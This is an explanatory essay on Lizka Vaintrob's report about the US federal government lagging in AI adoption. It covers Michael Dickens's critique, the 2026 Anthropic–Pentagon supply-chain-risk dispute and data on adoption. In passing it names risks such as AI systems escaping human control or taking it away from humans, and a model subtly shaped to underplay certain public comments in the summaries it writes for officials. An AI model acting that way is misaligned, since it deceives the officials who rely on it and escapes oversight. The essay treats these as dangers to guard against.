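# Lizka Vaintrob's "The AI Adoption Gap": the case for preparing the US government for advanced AI

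## Vaintrob's argument: how a government that lags on AI could lose sight and control of events

*The AI Adoption Gap*, a report by the researcher Lizka Vaintrob, examines how the United States federal government uses artificial intelligence and what could happen if it keeps using AI much less than private companies do. Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, published it on 1 April 2025. The report focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time and the tools people build on them. Vaintrob argues that the adoption gap, the difference between how much companies and the government use these systems, will probably widen. She argues that a government far enough behind will lose the ability to follow or oversee the changes advanced AI brings, and that a government rushing to catch up could also do serious harm.

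Vaintrob asks what happens to a slow government when technology changes much faster than usual. At the usual pace, a slow government is an old and mostly tolerable problem. The worry rests on a prediction Forethought makes on its *About us* page, that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a century of technological progress could fit into a few years. Forethought thinks this may happen soon.

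### Where the report came from

Vaintrob told readers on an online forum of the effective altruism movement that her report grew out of work on which uses of AI ought to come first. In its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought calls this "differential AI development", which means speeding up the kinds of AI that lower risk and sometimes slowing the kinds that raise it. The main paper, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), is about existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Its central argument is that speeding up a protective tool by even a few months could matter if people get the tool before the capability it protects against arrives. Since these tools protect people only if they are used, Forethought suggested preparing key institutions to adopt important applications quickly.

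Vaintrob said she then kept returning to the question of who would use AI, and how much. She expected AI companies to lead and feared that some groups that make very important decisions would fall behind. After briefly studying the federal government, she expected one of three bad outcomes. One part of the government, perhaps the Defense Department, might become unusually capable with AI and overtake the rest from within. The government might gradually become irrelevant while AI companies regulated themselves. Or a crisis might force it to adopt AI chaotically, in something like a wartime effort.

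Vaintrob hoped to reach people at think tanks who know government well but may attend to only one side of the issue. She did not expect policymakers to read the report. She also chose her emphasis for readers who already worry about existential risk, because in her experience they discuss the dangers of using AI far more than the benefits. She says she never quite settled whom the piece was for, and she hoped others would take up whatever was right in it. This helps explain why the report has long lists of possible harms and remedies, brief arguments, and no numerical estimate of how likely any of the harms are.

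### What adoption means

Vaintrob uses "adoption" to mean both individual use, as when an official drafts or analyses faster with an AI assistant, and deeper redesign, in which an agency automates a whole process or changes how it reaches decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on sensitive technology, might run systems that monitor compliance automatically and forecast supply chain disruptions. Legislators might use tools that gather information from many interested parties, look for compromises among them and check whether a proposed law conflicts with existing statutes.

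Most of her argument concerns the deeper level. If the staff of an export-control office write memos in half the time, the office still sees only the shipments they have time to check.

No single person or body decides how the federal government adopts AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how agencies buy and use it. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates government-wide purchasing deals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in NIST's latest notices), which tests advanced AI models. Vaintrob focuses mostly on civilian bodies like these, partly because they adopt AI more slowly than the military.

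Vaintrob expects the gap to widen, mainly because a fixed delay leaves the government further behind as AI progress accelerates. If *C*(*t*) is what the best AI systems can do at time *t*, and the government always runs a fixed time *L* behind the companies, the gap in capability is *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *L*). This difference stays constant if AI improves at a steady rate and grows if improvement accelerates. Vaintrob adds that companies that use AI well earn profits and experience that help them use it even better. She allows that the gap might not widen if AI progress stalls, if adoption becomes a top national priority, or if the government takes more direct control of AI development.

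### Why she wants the government to move sooner

Vaintrob wants the government to move quickly mainly because it may have to respond to existential challenges. She expects advanced AI to produce problems faster than officials are used to, and more technical ones. Ordinary competence may not be enough, because officials will need new tools to verify that a model is safe, audit a system without exposing private information, stop cyberattacks, and supervise AI agents acting on their own. Meanwhile, general turbulence will add to every agency's workload and leave less time for AI. The failures she has in mind include devastating pandemics, war between great powers, the breakdown of economic and social institutions, and AI systems that take control away from humans.

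Vaintrob argues that agencies need to act early because they can't acquire AI tools on the day they need them. They must first train staff, hire and vet specialists, and update old and sensitive systems. She gives a small example in a footnote to *The AI Adoption Gap*. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting and technology effort that began in early 2025, wanted an AI tool to help people navigate GSA's main portal. *Wired* reported that people would first have to map every database by hand and describe its columns, and Vaintrob treats the work as a project of several years.

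This reason for speed also depends on AI becoming useful for governing before it becomes so powerful that nothing a government does makes much difference. Vaintrob said on the forum that she expects such a period, and that earlier AI tools could greatly help a government do what it should do before superintelligence arrives. Anyone who thinks the period will be very short, or won't occur, has much less reason to care whether federal agencies adopt AI tools.

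Vaintrob's concern for democratic institutions starts from an analogy with the military, which adopts AI largely because it affects the balance of power between countries. She thinks AI could also shift the balance of power within a country. Groups that use capable AI well may make enormous profits, and they can turn money into political influence or use AI directly for lobbying and advocacy. She cites Standard Oil, which used its wealth and political connections to resist regulation for many years. AI companies have a further advantage because the government must buy from the firms it is supposed to oversee. An agency without experienced staff cannot judge what it is buying or compare the alternatives, and without its own resources it cannot build a substitute. Elected government could therefore lose much of its control over events while keeping all its formal powers.

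The last reason is the danger of rushed adoption. Adopting AI gradually lets an agency test systems, build expertise and add safeguards as it goes. Vaintrob thinks that if an agency waits, the pressure to automate will build until some event forces it to act. Her examples on the forum were a humiliating hack of government systems, a terrorist attack that an agency was too slow to prevent, and a prized project that stalls and angers the administration. Officials would then cut corners. They would also have fewer suppliers and less bargaining power than they do today, and the systems would be more capable and so more dangerous to deploy untested. Vaintrob said she was more confident of this point than of most. Her argument rests on plausibility, though, as she does not compare agencies that adopted a technology slowly with agencies that adopted it in haste.

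### Losing sight of events

Some of the harms that Vaintrob attributes to a lagging government concern what officials know and others concern what they can do, though she does not separate the two.

Vaintrob writes that without better tools for checking compliance, regulators could fail to understand or supervise increasingly consequential actions by AI companies and AI systems. Her precedent is the 2008 financial crisis, which she attributes at least partly to regulators' monitoring and understanding falling behind as the financial sector grew more complex. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, partly supports her. It found that policymakers were ill prepared and that key officials had lacked "a clear grasp" of the system they oversaw, in large part because important markets were opaque. But it also found excessive borrowing, breakdowns in corporate governance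 and lapses of ethics, which better monitoring alone would not have cured. AI tools can help regulators analyze information about opaque markets, but regulators also need the legal power to demand that information, which the tools don't provide.

A narrower danger is that the government cannot check what AI companies claim about the safety of their models or how they tested them. In May 2026, after Vaintrob wrote, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI evaluate their models before release. CIO Dive reported that these deals built on earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that testing would continue after deployment. Federal testers therefore have some independent information about the models, but how much they can learn from it depends on their skill and resources, the part of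 the problem Vaintrob stresses.

Vaintrob said on the forum that a government without technical staff would rely on outsiders to evaluate AI systems and even to tell it which policy options make sense. The outsiders may be honest and right, but nobody inside the government would be able to tell when they weren't.

Her most insidious case involves AI systems that someone has subtly shaped to advance an agenda. Suppose an agency uses a model to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, and the model slightly underplays one kind of objection. Each summary looks reasonable, and officials who read only the summaries have nothing to compare them with. This danger faces agencies that have adopted AI without the expertise to examine it. An agency that uses no AI is immune, so slow adoption does not produce this danger in the way it produces the others. The remedy is expertise, and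 using more AI without it would make things worse.

### Losing control of events

A government that understands events may still be unable to steer them. If it fails to pass and enforce sensible laws on AI development, AI companies regulate themselves by default. Vaintrob thinks this raises the chance that one of them releases a model nobody can control.

Suppliers may also gain leverage over the government. Vaintrob's example is Microsoft, which she says holds around 85% of the market for office software in the US government and appears unusually well insulated from government accountability. The figure matches an estimate in *Monoculture and Market Share* (Banting and Short, 2021), a study by the consultancy Omdia. Microsoft's dominance is hardly in doubt, but its exact share is uncertain. Google, Microsoft's main rival in this market, paid for the study together with a trade association.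 The estimate also covers state and local government as well as federal agencies, and Banting and Short planned a deeper survey to check their premises.

The harm that dominance can do is much better documented. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to break into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board, a panel of government and private experts, judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did, thanks to an alert that its own staff had written. That alert relied on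 a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, the G5, so the government's ability to monitor its own email depended partly on paying its supplier extra.

The same licence shows how such dependence grows. In 2021, after Russian hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal federal documents, the White House asked large technology firms for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered agencies the G5's security features free for a limited time, with consultants to install them. Former salespeople told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that they expected agencies to find it too costly to switch away. When the trial ended, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies did begin to pay, for a licence with a list price nearly 60% higher than that of the one many federal employees had used before. Microsoft answered that it had met an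 urgent request from the administration and that agencies were free to buy elsewhere. Agencies took the offer after a breach and without the usual competitive bidding, which resembles, on a small scale, the rush that Vaintrob fears.

In September 2025, GSA and Microsoft agreed on a package that included up to 12 months of free access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for millions of existing G5 users (Bloomberg Government, *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services*, 2025). Vaintrob uses Microsoft to show what happens to a buyer with too little expertise. But the government became dependent on Microsoft by using a great deal of its software, a point that critics of her argument emphasize.

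Power could also shift between parts of the state. If a few agencies know much more about AI than the rest, they can handle more work, and responsibility tends to move towards them. Vaintrob points out that this can happen without anyone intending it. The Defense Department already accounts for most federal spending on AI contracts, and Brookings found in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) that a handful of large agencies still do most of the adopting. Such an imbalance also matters for the separation of powers, because a congressional committee that cannot examine an automated programme has in practice handed part of its oversight to the department that runs it.

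Lastly, Vaintrob expects transformative technology to destabilise relations between countries, and thinks that preventing a large conflict may take strong international coordination. Agreements to coordinate often fail because neither side can confirm that the other is complying. Forethought lists AI tools for verifying treaties among the applications most worth speeding up, since an AI inspector might check compliance without leaking a country's secrets. A government that cannot use or assess such tools has less to offer in negotiations and less reason to trust what other countries tell it.

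### The dangers of adoption itself

This argument is half of what Vaintrob calls a "dual imperative". The other half is that using AI in government also creates major risks, which careful use can reduce but not eliminate.

Adopting AI can cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent. Whoever controls a government's AI systems may be able to decide what those systems do, perhaps in ways that successors find very hard to undo. They might also gain access to sensitive data or decide who can use the systems. In the extreme case, they could use this control to subvert democracy, and Vaintrob refers to work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Reliance on AI can also weaken the government's oversight of its suppliers, especially where agencies have automated critical work and few companies sell what they need.

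Agencies may also deploy AI unsafely. Long before any system could attempt a takeover, officials might sacrifice reliability for efficiency where reliability matters more. Automated military processes could escalate a conflict. Several automated systems could interact in ways no one predicted or open new routes for attackers. A sufficiently capable system might escape human control.

Other countries may see American adoption as a threat and automate faster in response, with less care on each round. Government purchases would also draw investment into AI development and might shorten the time society has to prepare for the most dangerous systems. Vaintrob adds that even steady, well-managed adoption could make officials less alert to danger, or make them want more automation than they can safely manage. She leaves out of scope the risk that a government could use automation to make harmful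 decisions persist, even if it had solved every technical difficulty.

### Why she rejects a choice between faster and slower

Vaintrob sees serious dangers in adopting AI both too slowly and too hastily, but she calls the question of which way the government should lean oversimplified and impractical. No single lever sets the pace of adoption across hundreds of offices, so there is no direct way to carry out a general position for or against speed. Taking such a position can also lead to bad decisions. A blanket push might remove an important safety check for a negligible gain, while a broad restriction might block uses that are valuable and fairly safe. She would rather judge each measure separately, starting with those that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff.

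Still, in a footnote to *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob writes that she expects adoption in the near future to be slower than the "ideal" pace, the one that would minimise the total risk. As agencies adopt AI faster, the risk from lagging falls and the risk from haste rises, and at some pace the sum of the two is lowest. Vaintrob thinks the government is on the slow side of that point, so adopting AI a little faster would reduce the total risk.

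Her case for acceleration depends heavily on the footnote, because the two halves of her dual imperative give no reason to prefer acceleration without it. The footnote is a judgement, and she does not try to identify the ideal pace. The obstacles she lists elsewhere, such as scarce talent and convoluted procurement, are good reasons to expect slow adoption, but they do not show that the government will be slower than it should be. The ideal pace also varies by use. It is presumably much faster for a drafting assistant at OMB than for an automated system in a military command, so the government could adopt the first too slowly and the second too hastily in the same year.

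## The critics' case: would government use of AI strengthen or weaken oversight?

Vaintrob posted her report on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, responded with a long critique. Dickens shares her fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants regulation to prevent a catastrophe. But he doubts that government use of AI would make good regulation more likely, and suspects it would make it less likely. He also told Vaintrob that she seemed to have chosen her conclusion first and justified it afterwards. She replied point by point, and Dickens said he had learned more from her reply than from the report.

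### Competence or willingness

Dickens thought the US government's lack of will to regulate AI mattered much more than its competence. His example was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which he considered competently written but which the governor vetoed in 2024. He argued that AI companies will dislike rules that constrain them, however well officials draft them, while polls show that most of the public supports such rules. He therefore thought the useful work was getting lawmakers to do what voters already want. He saw little point in asking how future safety rules might fail when the country had none aimed at preventing human extinction.

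Vaintrob replied that good regulation needs a government that is both competent and willing to regulate. She thought the government was not on track to be competent and that nobody should feel sure it would be willing. Much of AI policy assumes a federal government skilled enough to order companies to test their models and to tell when they haven't. She disagreed fairly strongly that getting any safety regulation at all should come first, but said she had no time to explain why.

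Another commenter suggested that a more competent government would make people more willing to regulate AI, since many oppose regulation because they think the government botches what it regulates. The reply was that improving competence across the whole government would take a long time, and public opinion would take even longer to catch up.

Congress has since provided some evidence. By early December 2026, its members had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to the news outlet Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval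 before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

The evidence so far favours Dickens. Congress has detailed draft bills but has not passed them, and NIST's tests of unreleased models still depend on voluntary agreements with companies.

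Competence would matter as soon as one of the bills passed. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator without skilled testers would have to either approve models based on the companies' own claims or delay them all. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which leaves little time to recruit people who can examine a frontier model and argue with its makers. But the competence these bills require is expert evaluation. That is a good reason to hire more technical staff at NIST, but a much weaker reason to use AI tools across the government, which is the part of Vaintrob's case that Dickens objected to.

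### Would officials restrict a technology they rely on?

Dickens's second objection is that officials who depend on AI will hesitate to restrict it, because doing so would hurt them. He noted that Vaintrob described Microsoft's hold on the government without asking whether AI companies would gain the same hold. He argued that if Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, its use in so many government procedures would surely make a ban less likely.

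Vaintrob shares this worry, but she replied that if the government doesn't use AI, its oversight will be ineffective or will pass to private companies anyway. She also expects companies to have the most influence over a government that has no experts of its own or buys from only one supplier. Another commenter was less worried because they expected agencies to use mostly older, fairly harmless systems that industry had already tested for years.

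Dickens also argued that government contracts raise AI companies' revenue and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. Vaintrob thought this effect was minor because private customers and investors provide far more money. Court records from 2026 partly support her view. The AI company Anthropic had a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, yet it estimated that losing all its federal and defence-related business would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. Anthropic had reason to stress its losses in a lawsuit, but if the estimate is roughly right, the government's direct purchases were small compared with the business it could influence through its contractors.

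Vaintrob and Dickens were partly discussing different kinds of bargaining power. Vaintrob had warned that the government would lose bargaining power as the AI industry became more concentrated. Dickens objected that governments, unlike companies, make laws. Vaintrob replied that she meant the government's power as a customer, which she thought was already limited with some large defence suppliers.

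### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and one of its main AI suppliers is relevant to most of these points. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024. Anthropic's terms always forbade the military to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. The limits did not seem to trouble the Defense Department, which gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

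In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits.

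Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except for the Pentagon and some others, which had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform for agencies that day, and the Treasury, the State Department and others soon stopped using it.

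The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the second statute. In their order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges attributed that designation to Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses. They did not want to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

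On 27 August Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company due process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government then told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, as MLex reported in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

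On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the statute and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The difference between the statutes therefore explains only part of the conflict, because the courts also reached opposite views on the Constitution from much the same events. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at a hearing in May, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

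Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse expected this because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now the second designation stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the president's order to the civilian agencies. In September the Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to follow by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

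### Who had the leverage

Anthropic could do little more than refuse to sign a contract and say why in public. The government could remove Claude from many of its offices within days and frighten the company's other customers, more than a hundred of which contacted Anthropic in alarm. Dickens was right that a government has powers no ordinary customer has. Judge Lin made a similar distinction when she held that the government had exercised "sovereign power, not contractual power".

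This is some evidence against Dickens's claim about dependence. The Pentagon used Claude in classified work, and Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, yet he was willing to lose it. He could do without it because, as he told Anthropic, he had many other vendors. That fits Vaintrob's advice to adopt AI while several companies still compete to supply it.

But dropping one supplier is much easier than regulating all of them. If a law slowed every frontier developer at once, officials would have no rival to switch to, and Dickens thinks they would resist this kind of restriction. The dispute does not test that directly, though there were some signs of dependence. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude, and it threatened to compel the company to supply the model shortly before declaring it a risk.

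In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin cited news reports from around that month that OMB was preparing protocols for agencies to use it and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. So agencies do not use only old, well-tested systems, though the commenter on the forum had hoped they would.

Dickens could also point out that the government used its leverage to remove limits on AI, including limits that its supplier considered necessary for safety. He had objected that governments often act against their people's interests, so making them more effective is not always an improvement. Vaintrob agreed and said this worried her somewhat, but she thought that having almost no governance of AI would be worse. She referred to the "narrow corridor", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that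 liberty survives only where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses does not prove that it planned mass surveillance or autonomous killing, but the possibility of such uses makes people hesitate to give a government more capable tools.

Others see a company trying to dictate to an elected government, which is close to Vaintrob's fear about private influence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical military AI keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what they can rely on. This argument is strongest where the supplier can interfere with an operation, but Lin found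 no evidence that Anthropic could.

The dispute also gives some support to Vaintrob's case for expertise inside government. The Pentagon's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Its lawyers later backed away from that claim, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust the company to supply honest updates. Staff who can test each new version thoroughly have less need to trust the supplier. However, Lin concluded that the security rationale was a pretext for retaliation, and if she is right, better testing would not have changed the outcome.

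The appeals court's ruling may affect other suppliers too. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Some companies might accept whatever terms the government offers, which would weaken private limits on government AI. Others might avoid federal work, which would leave agencies with fewer suppliers.

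### Is gradual adoption safer?

Dickens found it plausible that gradual adoption is safer than a rush, but he complained that Vaintrob offered only speculation, and he asked for rigorous arguments on both sides. She said she would welcome more analysis but did not supply any.

DOGE offers a partial test, because a new administration's priorities are one of the triggers she describes. By the time she published, DOGE had already used AI and reportedly planned a chatbot to make GSA's staff more productive. In some ways the effort looked like ordinary government technology work. GSA announced a simple version of the chatbot in March 2025, but work on it had begun under the previous administration. Despite the hurry, a security safeguard also held in one case, when GSA reportedly gave up on Cursor, a popular coding tool, because the company behind it had no plans to seek federal security authorisation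 soon.

DOGE's first year also didn't bring rapid adoption across the whole government, since Brookings found in January 2026 that a few agencies were doing most of it. DOGE therefore shows that pressure from the top can fail to produce rushed adoption on the scale Vaintrob fears, but it can't show how dangerous such adoption would be if it happened.

Vaintrob's scenario of careless adoption after a crisis remains untested. The closest case in 2026 is the Pentagon's replacement of Claude. The department had to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, whereas clearing the company for classified work had taken 18 months. But it was replacing one set of frontier models with another, after a crisis it had caused itself, and some of the new suppliers may already have had their clearances. The quick uptake of Mythos is another possible example, though Anthropic had briefed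 senior officials before making the model available outside the company. There is no public evidence in either case that agencies skipped tests and suffered for it.

In the dispute, agencies cut off Claude before they knew what depended on it. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to identify their dependencies and look for alternatives. Agencies that build AI into their work evidently risk a rushed withdrawal as well as a rushed adoption, and Vaintrob's argument for starting early does not address the risk of a rushed withdrawal.

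### Does the cause deserve priority?

Another commenter agreed that the government should make better use of AI but doubted that people worried about existential risk should spend their limited time and money on it. The commenter argued that plenty of people already care about efficient government, and that many of Vaintrob's proposals would make the state more capable in general without targeting the most serious dangers.

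Vaintrob said she was unsure how high the cause should rank, and she was not asking any foundation to hire someone to fund it. But she suspected that few people working on government efficiency seriously consider that AI might soon transform the world, and she thought anyone who did would approach the work differently. She compared the problem to respiratory disease. Nearly everyone would like fewer infections, but a person who fears an engineered pandemic has an extra reason to value protective equipment, and should expect the rest of the world to invest too little in it.

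She also feared that some work meant to reduce AI risk was making things worse by obstructing useful adoption. Some of the White House's 2024 guidance to agencies had looked good to her at first but seemed harmful after she studied the subject.

Vaintrob's claim that government adoption of AI is neglected was probably stronger in 2025 than it is now. Since then, for reasons unrelated to existential risk, the administration has pressed agencies to use AI and suppliers have offered it to them cheaply or free. Both have less incentive to pay for independent testing or to prepare agencies for suddenly losing a supplier, so a funder who accepts Vaintrob's argument would now do more good by supporting that work than by promoting adoption in general.

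## Is the federal government falling behind, and is the gap growing?

Vaintrob's argument assumes that federal agencies use frontier AI less than companies do and that the gap will grow. Much of her 2025 evidence covered the whole public sector, and some compared unlike things. Newer data suggest that government employees now use AI about as widely as other workers, but agencies still have few AI specialists. The deeper adoption she cares about most is still hard to compare.

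### The evidence in 2025

Vaintrob's best evidence that the gap is growing comes from job listings. Using data from Lightcast, a firm that collects job postings, Makridis and Alterovitz found in *AI in the US Public Sector vs. Private Sector* that the AI-related share of private listings grew from 0.5% in 2017 to roughly 2% in 2023, while the public share stayed near 0.25%. The ratio between them therefore rose from about two to about eight. Vaintrob wrote that private listings were four times more likely to be AI-related, but her footnote gives the same 2% and 0.25% as the source, and it is unclear where the "four" came from.

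The size of this gap depends on what counts as an AI job. The Atlanta Fed's *By Degrees* (2025) also used Lightcast data, but under its definition, the share of all US postings requiring AI skills rose only from 1.0% in 2017 to 1.3% in 2023. Job postings also measure the hiring of specialists, so they can miss an office that gives all its staff a chatbot without hiring a specialist.

Vaintrob's survey evidence is weaker. She compared a survey in which 12% of public-sector respondents said their organisation had adopted generative AI with an estimate that over 28% of American adults use it for work. The 12% comes from *New survey* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI services to governments. AWS questioned 839 IT decision-makers, some of whom worked for schools, hospitals and nonprofits. The 28% comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), for which Bick, Blandin and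 Deming asked individuals about their own use. They later put the figure at 26% of employed people. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a quarter of an organisation's staff could use AI even if the organisation hadn't adopted it.

Comparing organisations with organisations could even reverse the result. Bick and colleagues note that a Census Bureau survey put generative AI adoption among businesses at only 5.4% in February 2024, although that was months before Amazon's survey and included many small firms. The wording of the question matters too. Route Fifty's *Trust and security are top concerns in the public sector’s use* (2024) reported that 28% of Amazon's respondents described generative AI as already integrated or broadly used in their organisation. SAS's *New study* offers a fairer comparison, though SAS, like Amazon, sells AI software. It found that 44% of government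 respondents used generative AI, against 54% in other sectors. That supports Vaintrob's claim that government is behind but makes the gap look much smaller.

Vaintrob's contract figures show a divide in AI spending between the Defense Department and the rest of the government. By August 2023, agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts. The Defense Department accounted for $557 million of that, according to TIME, or about 82%. Vaintrob points out that the department usually accounts for less than half of federal IT spending. The $675 million total comes from *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), which counts contracts whose descriptions mention AI.

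In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) applied the same method to contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion, and the contracts' potential value, the most the government might eventually pay, was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value, and all other agencies together for about $1 billion. But low civilian spending is poor evidence of low civilian use, because the method doesn't count ordinary software licences that include an AI assistant, and suppliers have offered agencies AI cheaply or free.

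Vaintrob also mentioned signs that the government was catching up. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, and OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that agencies could run in their own cloud systems. She warned that many of the disclosed uses were only tests and many were unsophisticated. Stanford computer scientists reviewed federal uses of AI in 2020 and judged that only about 30% of those they could assess were highly sophisticated.

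### Why she expects the gap to widen

Vaintrob's prediction is based more on the causes of slow adoption, most of which are old, than on these figures. Agencies hold sensitive data under many different rules, and some of it is still on paper. They lack technical staff, are slow to make purchases, and run outdated systems that need strong security. Officials gain little from saving money or improving a service, so they have little reason to risk an experiment that might fail.

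Brookings explains how some of these barriers work in its April 2026 study of federal adoption. Agencies begin preparing a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, so they must guess what AI will cost and what it will be able to do by then. Security officials authorise a system as it stands at the time, and a major change usually triggers another assessment. Agencies may need approval to collect public feedback on a new tool, and getting it can take six to nine months. Pay is another obstacle, as private employers advertised salaries about 50% higher for AI jobs in the listings that Makridis and Alterovitz studied. But Brookings heard in interviews that the scarcity of promotions was a bigger problem.

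Persistent barriers explain why agencies adopt AI slowly, but they don't necessarily make agencies fall further behind, since a constant obstacle may cause only a constant delay. Vaintrob therefore adds that companies gain profits and experience from using AI, get early access to new models, and must adapt or lose business. An agency that uses AI well also gains experience, but its budget doesn't automatically grow.

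To judge Vaintrob's argument about a fixed delay, suppose that AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every six months, and that the government is always a year behind the companies.

| Years from the start | Companies | Government | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 4 |

The difference grows quickly, as Vaintrob says, but the companies' systems are always four times as capable as the government's. The ratio is 2^(*L*/*d*), where *L* is the lag and *d* is the doubling time, so it stays constant as long as both do. It rises to 8 if the lag lengthens to 18 months, or if capability starts to double every four months instead of every six. So the relative gap widens only if the lag grows or progress is faster than exponential.

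Neither the difference nor the ratio matters more in general, because capability has no natural unit. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in the table would also be constant. The lag is easier to interpret, as the time during which a company, a criminal group or a foreign state can use a capability that an agency can't yet use or defend against. With faster progress, more new capabilities would appear during each year of lag, so a version of Vaintrob's worry still applies even if the ratio stays constant.

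The lag in access to the newest models can now be short. Some agencies reportedly began deploying Mythos around the month Anthropic announced it. But the barriers above mostly delay what comes after an agency gets access.

### How many employees use AI

The best recent comparison of the two sectors is a survey by the polling company Gallup from the last quarter of 2025. In that survey, 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41% of private-sector employees (Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, March 2026). Private-sector employees were still more likely to use it at least a few times a week, by 25% to 21%. In the second quarter of 2023, only 17% of public-sector employees had used AI at all.

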